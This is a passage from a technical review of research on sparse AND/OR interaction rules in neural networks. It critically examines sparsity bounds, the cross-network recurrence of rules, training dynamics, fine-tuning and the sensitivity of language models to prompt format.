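| Upper bound from the theorem | 198 | 293 | 184 |

The constant $p$ ranged from about 0.9 to 1.5. With $p = 1.5$, keeping half of the words preserves at least 35% of the average score. In the three-input example, $p$ would have to be about 3.7, because the score jumps from an average of 4/3 to 6 when the last variable appears.

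The percentages in the first row are probably too high. Ren and colleagues discarded texts whose full version scored only slightly higher than the masked one, with a cutoff of 1, 2 or 3 depending on the model. If the score hardly rises overall, its average is more likely to fall at some point between the masked and full versions, so this step probably removed many of the inputs that would have failed.

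The assumption about high orders held approximately. After removing small errors from the outputs, Ren and colleagues found that the high-order rules of all three models usually had weights close to zero. They computed the bound with ten variables and $M$ set to 9, which excludes only the rule that needs all ten. That rule was sometimes salient, and leaving it out lowered the average count for OPT-1.3B from 29.06 to 28.73. If both figures cover the same texts, the rule was salient in about a third of them.

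The bounds are several times larger than the counts but well below 1,024. With the measured $\eta^{(k)}$, each bound equals the total absolute weight divided by the threshold, so a bound of 184 to 293 means that the absolute weights sum to about 9 to 15 times the largest one. This is evidence that the weight is concentrated in a few rules, but it comes from measuring the weights, not from the assumptions.

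### How 847 rules can satisfy the assumptions

A constructed example shows how little the assumptions guarantee with ten variables. Suppose that a network's score depends only on how many variables are present:

| Variables kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |

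The score rises at every step, and the drop under masking is within the limit for $p = 1.3$, which is inside the range that Ren and colleagues measured. The Harsanyi dividends are:

| Order | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 2, 3, 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 10 | 210 | 252 | 210 | 120 | 45 | 176 |
| Weight of each | 0.1 | 0.03 | −0.10 | 0.18 | −0.21 | 0.14 | 0 |

No rule above order 8 has any weight, so the function meets all three assumptions. Yet 847 of its AND rules have nonzero weights, each more than 5% of the largest in magnitude. Rules of the same order have the same sign, so weights cancel only between orders. The rules of order 6 add up to 37.8 and those of order 7 to −25.2, although the full score is only 1. The theorem still holds because $\delta$ can be large enough to allow such totals, but its bound then excludes very little.

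The function is nevertheless almost linear. Ten single-variable rules, each with a weight of 0.1, predict all 1,024 scores to within 0.05. Allowing that much error reduces the list from 847 rules to ten.

### Two criteria and a tolerance

The group's 2026 proof uses such an allowance. It covers AND and OR rules together, permits an error of up to $\varepsilon$ on each masked input, and drops the limit on order. After shifting and rescaling the score so that it starts at 0 and is at most about 1 on the full input, the researchers require two things of the average score $\bar v^{(k)}$ with $k$ variables kept:

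- *Monotonicity.* The average rises whenever $k$ does.
- *Smoothness.* The step from one average to the next changes only gradually: $|\bar v^{(k+2)} - 2\bar v^{(k+1)} + \bar v^{(k)}| \leq c/n$ for a constant $c$.

In the function with 847 rules, successive steps never differ by more than 0.04, so it is smooth with $c = 0.4$.

The new upper bound on the number of salient rules is

$$\frac{M}{\eta\,\varepsilon}.$$

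In this formula, $M$ is a sum of weights rather than the largest order. Each order gets one total weight for its AND rules and another for its OR rules, chosen so that together the totals reproduce every average score to within $\varepsilon$. Many choices are possible, and $M$ is the smallest possible sum of the absolute totals. The number $\eta$ again measures cancellation and equals the sum of the absolute totals in the extracted list divided by the sum of the absolute weights of its individual rules.

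Take ten variables, an average score that rises in a straight line from 0 to 1, and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.02. The predicted score for the full input must be at least 0.98, so the totals must add up to at least 0.98. Single-variable rules with that total match every average closely enough, so $M = 0.98$. The bound then depends on how much the weights cancel:

| $\eta$ | Upper bound on the number of rules | Share of the 2,046 candidates |
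|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 98 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 490 | 24% |
| 0.024 | about 2,040 | nearly 100% |

So the bound is far below the number of candidates unless cancellation is severe. It is also small for the function with 847 AND rules. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, that function's $M$ is at most 1, and the ten single-variable rules have no cancellation, so the bound is at most 20. With only a few variables, however, the bound is useless. Three variables have only 14 candidate rules, which is already fewer than the bound of 49.

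The formula also has a weak point in its use of $M$. The number of salient rules is at most the total absolute weight divided by $\varepsilon$, and this weight equals the sum of the absolute order totals in the extracted list, divided by $\eta$. The formula uses $M$ for that sum, but $M$ is only the smallest value that the averages allow, and the actual sum may be larger.

For example, suppose that a has weight 1, b has weight 2, and the pair {c, d} has weight −1. The average scores are 0, 0.75, 1.33, 1.75 and 2. Single-variable rules with a total of 1 and OR rules on pairs with a total of 1 would give the same averages, so $M$ is 2 if the match must be exact. The actual list has a total absolute weight of 4, and no exact list can have less, because the scores of the masked inputs range from −1 to 3. No weights cancel within an order, so $\eta = 1$, and the formula gives $2/\varepsilon$ where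 the argument justifies only $4/\varepsilon$.

To see how large $M$ usually is, the researchers generated 10,000 random sequences of average scores that meet both criteria, for each choice of $n$, $c$ and $\varepsilon$. They report the value of $M$ that 95% don't exceed. This value describes typical sequences rather than the worst case, and real networks may produce sequences that differ from random ones.

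The researchers found that most inputs meet both criteria and that $\eta$ isn't extremely small in real networks. For images, though, they counted rules and checked the criteria on different variables. They counted rules for ten blocks of a 5 × 5 grid, leaving the other 15 visible, but checked the criteria after merging all 25 blocks into 13 larger variables, all of which they could mask. Inputs that meet the criteria on those 13 variables might not meet them on the original ten.

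Computing $\eta$ also requires the extracted weights, and anyone who has those can count the salient rules directly. The bound therefore helps explain why there are few salient rules, but it can't replace extracting them.

### Parity and noise

Some functions have no short list. The standard example is parity, where the score is 1 if the number of variables present is odd and 0 if it is even. In the formula for the weight of a rule of order $k$, all the outputs equal to 1 have the same sign, and there are $2^{k-1}$ of them. The weight is therefore

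$$I(S) = (-1)^{k-1}\, 2^{k-1}.$$

For the parity of ten variables, all 1,023 non-empty sets have nonzero weights. Single variables have weight 1, pairs −2, triples 4, and the rule on all ten variables −512. Dropping rules whose weights are below 5% of the largest in magnitude still leaves 386 rules, all of order 6 or higher. Using only OR rules gives weights of the same sizes. Parity also violates monotonicity as badly as possible, because the average score alternates between 0 and 1 as variables appear.

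Ren and colleagues trained a three-layer network to judge the parity of ten-digit binary sequences. It classified all 1,000 training sequences correctly, and its $p$ was between 9.9 and 19.7. With $p = 9.9$, keeping half the digits may preserve as little as 0.1% of the average score. They measured only $p$ for this network, so the experiment doesn't show how many rules the network had.

They regard parity as an untypical task that involves "no inference patterns". "Untypical" is fair, since few people would expect a photograph's class to depend on whether an odd number of patches is visible. But parity does have a simple pattern, which AND and OR rules describe poorly. A program can follow it by switching between "odd" and "even" each time it encounters another variable. Parity also needs only two Fourier coefficients, a constant and one for the full set of variables.

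Random noise causes a different problem. If the outputs contain independent errors, the error in a weight of order $k$ has $2^k$ times their variance. Suppose a network has ten variables and a single true rule of weight 1, and every output contains normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. On average, the noise would give about 380 false rules a weight above 0.05 in absolute value, most of them of orders 4 to 7.

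The noise barely affects the average scores. For instance, 252 masked inputs keep exactly five variables, so the error in their average has a standard deviation of about 0.0006. A noisy network can therefore satisfy monotonicity and smoothness and still have hundreds of rules in its exact list. But it violates the 2024 assumption about high orders, since the typical error is largest for the rule on all ten variables. The 2026 proof allows the list to miss each output by 0.02, so the list doesn't have to reproduce most of the errors that noise adds to the outputs.

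### Short lists that fail the criteria

The language models had more salient rules on inputs whose average didn't always rise, but still only 43 to 80 of the 1,024 candidates. This doesn't contradict the theorem, whose assumptions are meant to be sufficient for sparsity and needn't be necessary. Some very short lists violate them:

- *Negation.* Suppose that "good" adds 3 to a score and the pair {not, good} subtracts 5. With no words, one word and both words present, the average scores are 0, 1.5 and −2. The average falls at the end, although there are only two rules.
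- *A phrase.* If "take it easy" has a single rule on all three words, the average is zero until all three are present. No value of $p$ satisfies the bounded drop, since any positive fraction of the final score is more than zero.
- *Synonyms.* If any of ten words is enough to add 1, the average jumps from 0 to 1 with the first word and then stays there. It violates smoothness unless $c$ is at least 10, yet one OR rule describes it exactly.

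Ren and colleagues suggest that some inputs lack a rising average because language models are hard to train fully. Negation offers another explanation. A well-trained network should become less confident that a review is positive when "not" appears before "good", so the network may be handling some of these inputs correctly.

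## Whether the rules recur across inputs, networks and training

An accurate list of rules for one sentence may explain little about how the network processes the next one. Li and Zhang worried that the weights might be only a mathematical transformation, so they tested whether the same rules recur in other inputs and other networks, which the algebra doesn't guarantee.

### Three tests of recurrence

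Their first test compares inputs of the same class, such as motorbikes divided into the same labelled parts. Li and Zhang extract the salient rules for each input and put the $k$ rules that are most often salient into a dictionary $D_k$. If $\Omega_x$ is the set of salient rules for input $x$, the dictionary's coverage is

$$\rho(k) = \text{average over } x \text{ of } \frac{|D_k \cap \Omega_x|}{|\Omega_x|}.$$

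For networks trained on tables, images and 3D shapes, a dictionary of 30 to 100 rules usually covered more than 60% to 80% of an input's salient rules.

In the second test, Li and Zhang compared networks trained for the same task but with different starting weights or different architectures. Given the same input, between 50% and 95% of one network's salient rules were also salient in the other. The share was higher among the first network's strongest rules. Randomly chosen sets of rules usually overlapped by less than 5%.

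The third test measures how consistently a rule pushes the score in the same direction. For each rule, Li and Zhang count the inputs of one class on which it raises the score and those on which it lowers it, then divide the larger count by the total. The average was usually above 0.8. This is weaker evidence of consistency than it appears, because the lowest possible value is 0.5 and random signs would give about 0.62 for a rule that is salient in ten inputs.

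Li and Zhang call this measure discrimination power, but they compute it within one class. So a rule based on the forehead that raised the "eyeglasses" score for every face, with or without glasses, would get the maximum value of 1.

### Wrong labels, noisy inputs and a shortcut

Li and Zhang also describe three cases in which networks don't learn rules of this kind. In the first, they trained networks to locate a device from wireless signal strengths, but gave some training examples random labels. As they added more wrong labels, the dictionaries covered fewer of the salient rules, and the rules' directions became less consistent. The same happened in the second case, when they mixed noise into the inputs.

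These failures are good evidence that recurrence doesn't come from the algebra alone, because a network trained on wrong labels also has an exact list of rules, yet its rules recur less.

In the third case, the researchers recoloured photographs so that every bird was blue and every background red. Networks trained on these images could rely on colour, and they gave relatively little weight to rules that combine several patches. Li and Zhang treat this as a failure to learn transferable concepts, but here they measured only the weight given to these combinations. A rule based on a single blue patch could recur in many images, and it would correctly show that the network relies on colour.

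### Faces, motorbikes and language models

In their 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues repeated the dictionary test on 50 faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and 100 motorbikes from ShapeNet, a collection of 3D shapes. Each face and motorbike had nine labelled parts. A dictionary of 100 rules covered 83.0% of the salient rules for the faces and 68.7% for the motorbikes.

They also compared two pairs of language models: Qwen2.5-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and Phi-4 with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Both models in a pair received the same prompt, and the score was the log odds of a next token that both ranked first. A rule counted as shared if it was salient in both models with the same sign. Rules of orders 1 and 2 were shared most. There were too few rules of orders 8 to 10 to draw conclusions about them.

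The comparison of language models favours agreement in two ways. It uses only tokens on which the models already agree, and it extracts the rules jointly with the method from *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs*, whose penalty favours rules that both networks share. Extracting each network's rules separately can understate agreement, since even two runs on the same network and sentence can produce different rules. Applying the joint method to a trained model and an untrained one would show how much sharing the method itself creates.

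### How much overlap to expect by chance

Nine parts allow 511 AND rules and 511 OR rules, so a random dictionary of 100 rules would cover about 10% of the salient ones. Choosing the most frequent rules after seeing the data raises coverage. If each of the 50 faces had 40 salient rules picked at random, the 100 most frequent would cover about 23%, far below the measured 83.0%.

A preference for small rules is harder to exclude. Only 81 different rules involve one or two parts: nine on single parts, and 36 AND rules and 36 OR rules on pairs. If most salient rules were this small, a dictionary of all 81 would cover most of them, even if the faces had few rules in common.

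The same problem affects the 5% overlap between random sets in Li and Zhang's comparison of networks. Ten variables form 55 sets of one or two variables. If two networks each had 30 salient rules drawn at random from those 55 sets, they would share 55% of their rules on average, which is within the range Li and Zhang measured.

The inputs also resemble one another. Every face, for example, has a nose between two eyes. In one test on tic-tac-toe, Li and Zhang used only boards with the same winning row, which makes a rule on that row more likely to recur.

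A useful control would be to shuffle each input's weights among rules of the same order, which would preserve the preference for small rules but remove any real match between inputs. Another would be to test an untrained network on the same faces, which would show how much of the recurrence comes from the layout of faces and the masking.

### An older comparison of trained networks

In 2023, *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* compared networks using only AND weights, which avoids the problem of choosing between equally good mixed lists. The researchers trained pairs of networks with the same architecture but different starting weights, and measured the similarity of their weights $I$ and $I'$ by

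$$J = \frac{\sum_S \min(|I(S)|, |I'(S)|)}{\sum_S \max(|I(S)|, |I'(S)|)}.$$

On three tabular datasets, the similarity between two five-layer networks ranged from 0.25 to 0.38 after ordinary training and from 0.47 to 0.63 after adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to fool the network. Fewer rules also explained the same share of the effects in the adversarially trained networks.

The formula ignores signs, so two networks with opposite weights would score 1. Two unrelated lists of normally distributed weights would score about 0.41 by chance, higher than the ordinary five-layer networks scored on any of the three tables. If each list instead had equal weights on a random tenth of the rules and zeros elsewhere, the score would be about 0.05.

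The ordinary networks' scores are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how their weights are distributed. The increase after adversarial training is better evidence of agreement, because the adversarially trained networks had sparser lists, which should lower the score expected by chance.

### Why small rules carry over better

One could test whether a rule applies to new data by searching for it in test inputs, which for text would mean finding many sentences that contain the same words. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, propose a quicker method, which is to train a second network on the test data. They call this network a baseline model, a name unrelated to baseline values. A rule from the first network counts as generalisable if it is also salient in the baseline model, with the same sign, on the same input.

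Zhang and colleagues applied this idea to Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. They split its training images in half and trained a VGG-16 image network on each half. More than 70% of the first-order effects were generalisable, compared with 32.75% at order 6. Across all orders, 42.7% of the positive effects and 31.6% of the negative effects were generalisable.

*Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (2025) compared rules from training inputs with rules from test inputs and found a similar trend. In image networks and a small language model, the two sets were more alike at low orders than at high orders.

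Some of this decline would occur by chance, because there are few low-order rules and many of them may be salient in any network. Suppose that the second network had the following shares of salient rules, unrelated to the rules of the first:

| | Order 1 | Order 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed share of possible rules that are salient | 90% | 10% |
| Assumed share of those that are positive | 80% | 50% |
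| Chance that a positive rule carries over | 72% | 5% |
| Measured share that carries over | over 70% | 32.75% |

With these assumptions, the first-order figure would be no better than chance, while the sixth-order figure would be strong evidence of shared learning. The real proportions may be very different, so the study would need to report chance levels for each order.

Small independent differences between the two networks' outputs would also affect an AND weight of order 6 almost six times as much as one of order 1. Two networks could therefore appear to have different complex rules even if they had learned nearly the same function.

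Agreement between networks does not show that a rule works beyond the kind of data they were trained on. Two networks trained on similar photographs may both learn to recognise boats by the water around them. That rule works on more photographs of the same kind, but would fail on a boat in a car park.

### Two phases of training, or three

Zhang and colleagues also tracked a VGG-16 through 256 epochs, or passes through the training data. At first, medium- and high-order rules lost strength relative to low-order rules. After eight epochs, most of the strength was in low-order rules, especially orders 1 and 2. Medium- and high-order rules then grew stronger again as the network overfitted, meaning it learned details of the training images that didn't help with new ones.

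*Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* describes the same two phases. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues reported that the phases coincide with changes in the gap between the network's test and training error. They found this pattern across various architectures and tasks.

He and colleagues divide the course of training into three phases:

1. The network loses many rules that don't generalise and learns a few simple ones that do.
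2. It learns more complex rules, which generalise less well. The test error still falls, but more and more slowly.
3. It learns further complex rules, most of which don't generalise. The gap between test and training error widens, and the test error may rise.

In the middle phase, high-order rules are already growing, but the network is still getting better on new data. Stopping training at the first sign of this growth would therefore be too early.

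Zhang and colleagues rescale the weights at each stage to correct for the growth of the network's outputs, so the measurements show relative strength. If medium-order weight doubled from 5 to 10 while low-order weight rose from 5 to 40, the medium-order share would fall from 50% to 20%. A shrinking share therefore doesn't prove that the network has removed any rules.

*Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) associates normal learning with weights that decrease as order rises, and overfitting with a spindle-shaped distribution that is widest at medium orders. Independent errors in the outputs would produce a similar bulge, so the late growth may mean that the network responds more erratically to masked inputs rather than that it has learned many distinct complex patterns. Researchers could test whether such rules cause overfitting by penalising them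 during training and checking whether the gap between training and test error narrows.

### Phrases behind wrong grammar judgements

In *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, the And-Or graphs described earlier traced wrong judgements of grammar to the phrases "John placed" and "she was", but each diagnosis comes from a single sentence. An engineer could follow up by extracting rules from other sentences that contain the same phrase. If the phrase usually has a large weight of the same sign, more training examples containing it might correct the fault. If its weight varies widely, the surrounding words probably matter more.

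### What fine-tuning removes and adds

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues used the rules to study supervised fine-tuning, in which a language model trains further on example prompts and answers. They fine-tuned seven combinations of model and data set. The data were Reddit comments labelled by emotion, legal questions, and general instructions. At each stage, they sorted the rules into three groups:

- *Removed rules* were salient before fine-tuning but no longer are.
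- *Preserved rules* have been salient at every stage so far.
- *New rules* are all the other rules that are salient now.

Most removals happened within the first 1,000 training steps. The removed rules were mostly of high order, their positive and negative weights nearly cancelled, and almost none also appeared in a comparison model with a different architecture. Preserved rules were mostly of low order, and in most cases rules shared with the comparison model made up more than half of their total weight. Few new rules appeared early, but many appeared later, when the gap between training and test error was growing, and most of these were of high order. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning mainly removes noise for a short time, after which the model overfits.

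The useful stage of training is short only relative to the full run of 30 epochs. Each step used 64 examples, so 1,000 steps used 64,000, more than the entire collection of about 58,000 Reddit comments. Overfitting is unsurprising after 30 passes through the same data. The results support stopping early, but not the researchers' further claim that a small number of examples is enough.

The evidence that the removed rules are noise is also weaker than it looks, because the comparison model was itself fine-tuned on the same data. If both models had a useful rule before fine-tuning and lost it during fine-tuning, the rule would count as specific to one model. Comparing the models before either was fine-tuned would be fairer.

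Rules whose weights cancel may still be meaningful. Suppose "good" adds 3 to a score and {not, good} subtracts 3. The weights cancel when both words are present, but together the two rules describe how "not" negates "good".

Another test used one group of rules at a time to predict the answer, and preserved rules predicted it more accurately than removed ones. But this largely repeats the finding about cancellation, because if a group's weights sum to zero, the predicted probability of the right token is always 0.5, however well the rules describe masked prompts.

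Unstable extraction could produce part of the pattern. A slight change in the model might lead the optimisation to a different, equally short list of rules. Many weak rules would then seem to disappear at the first measurement, while the strong ones remained. Instability wouldn't easily explain why so many new rules appear only later. Extracting rules repeatedly from an unchanged model would show how many seem to appear or disappear without any training.

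The study also covers only the first token of each answer. This may be enough when the answer is the name of an emotion, but the first token of a legal argument reveals little about the reasoning that follows.

### Prompts that differ only in format

Qin and colleagues tested whether rules persist after trivial changes to a prompt, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". They gave 50 open-source language models multiple-choice questions in five formats. The input variables were the words of the question and its options, while the format words stayed in place as background.

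The score for each rule that was salient in at least one of two formats is the change in its weight between them, divided by the average of its two absolute weights. A rule that keeps the same weight scores 0, one that doubles scores 0.67, and one that changes sign scores 2, the maximum. The models' averages ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Even the lowest average equals the score of a rule whose weight grew about 4.5-fold.

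When the change of format altered the model's answer, about half of the salient rules changed sign, and only 2.7% to 6.8% kept both their sign and roughly their size. Even when the answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the rules changed substantially in the examples that Qin and colleagues examined. They interpret this as instability that can't be seen from the answers alone.

That may be right, but unrelated lists would give similar numbers. Random signs disagree half the time. If the sizes of the weights were also random and followed an exponential distribution, the average score would be 1.5, or higher after selecting the salient rules. Changing the case of one word seems unlikely to replace nearly everything a model has learned about a question. Extraction probably accounts for some of the instability, especially since this study allows no error on the masked outputs, so small fluctuations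 pass directly into the weights.

Comparisons between models are more reliable than the scores themselves. Models with lower scores also gave more consistent answers, and the ranking hardly changed when the researchers varied the threshold for salient rules. Four factors went with lower sensitivity:

- *Instruction training.* Almost all instruct and chat models scored lower than the base models they came from.
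- *Size.* Within a model family, larger models scored lower.
- *Architecture.* Dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, scored lower than mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of them. The difference remained when the number of parameters in use was similar.
- *Examples in the prompt.* Adding a single worked example usually gave the largest drop, and further examples helped less.

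Low-order rules improved the most in each case, while high-order rules remained unstable. The same conclusions held for open-ended questions, paraphrased prompts and reordered instructions.

Qin and colleagues infer that models learn stable simple rules more easily than stable complex ones. Alternatively, these factors might make a model's real responses larger relative to small fluctuations in its outputs. Low-order weights would then become steadier, while high-order weights would still contain mostly amplified fluctuations. Comparing instruct and base models also can't isolate the effect of supervised fine-tuning, because many instruct models have had other training, such as learning from human preferences.
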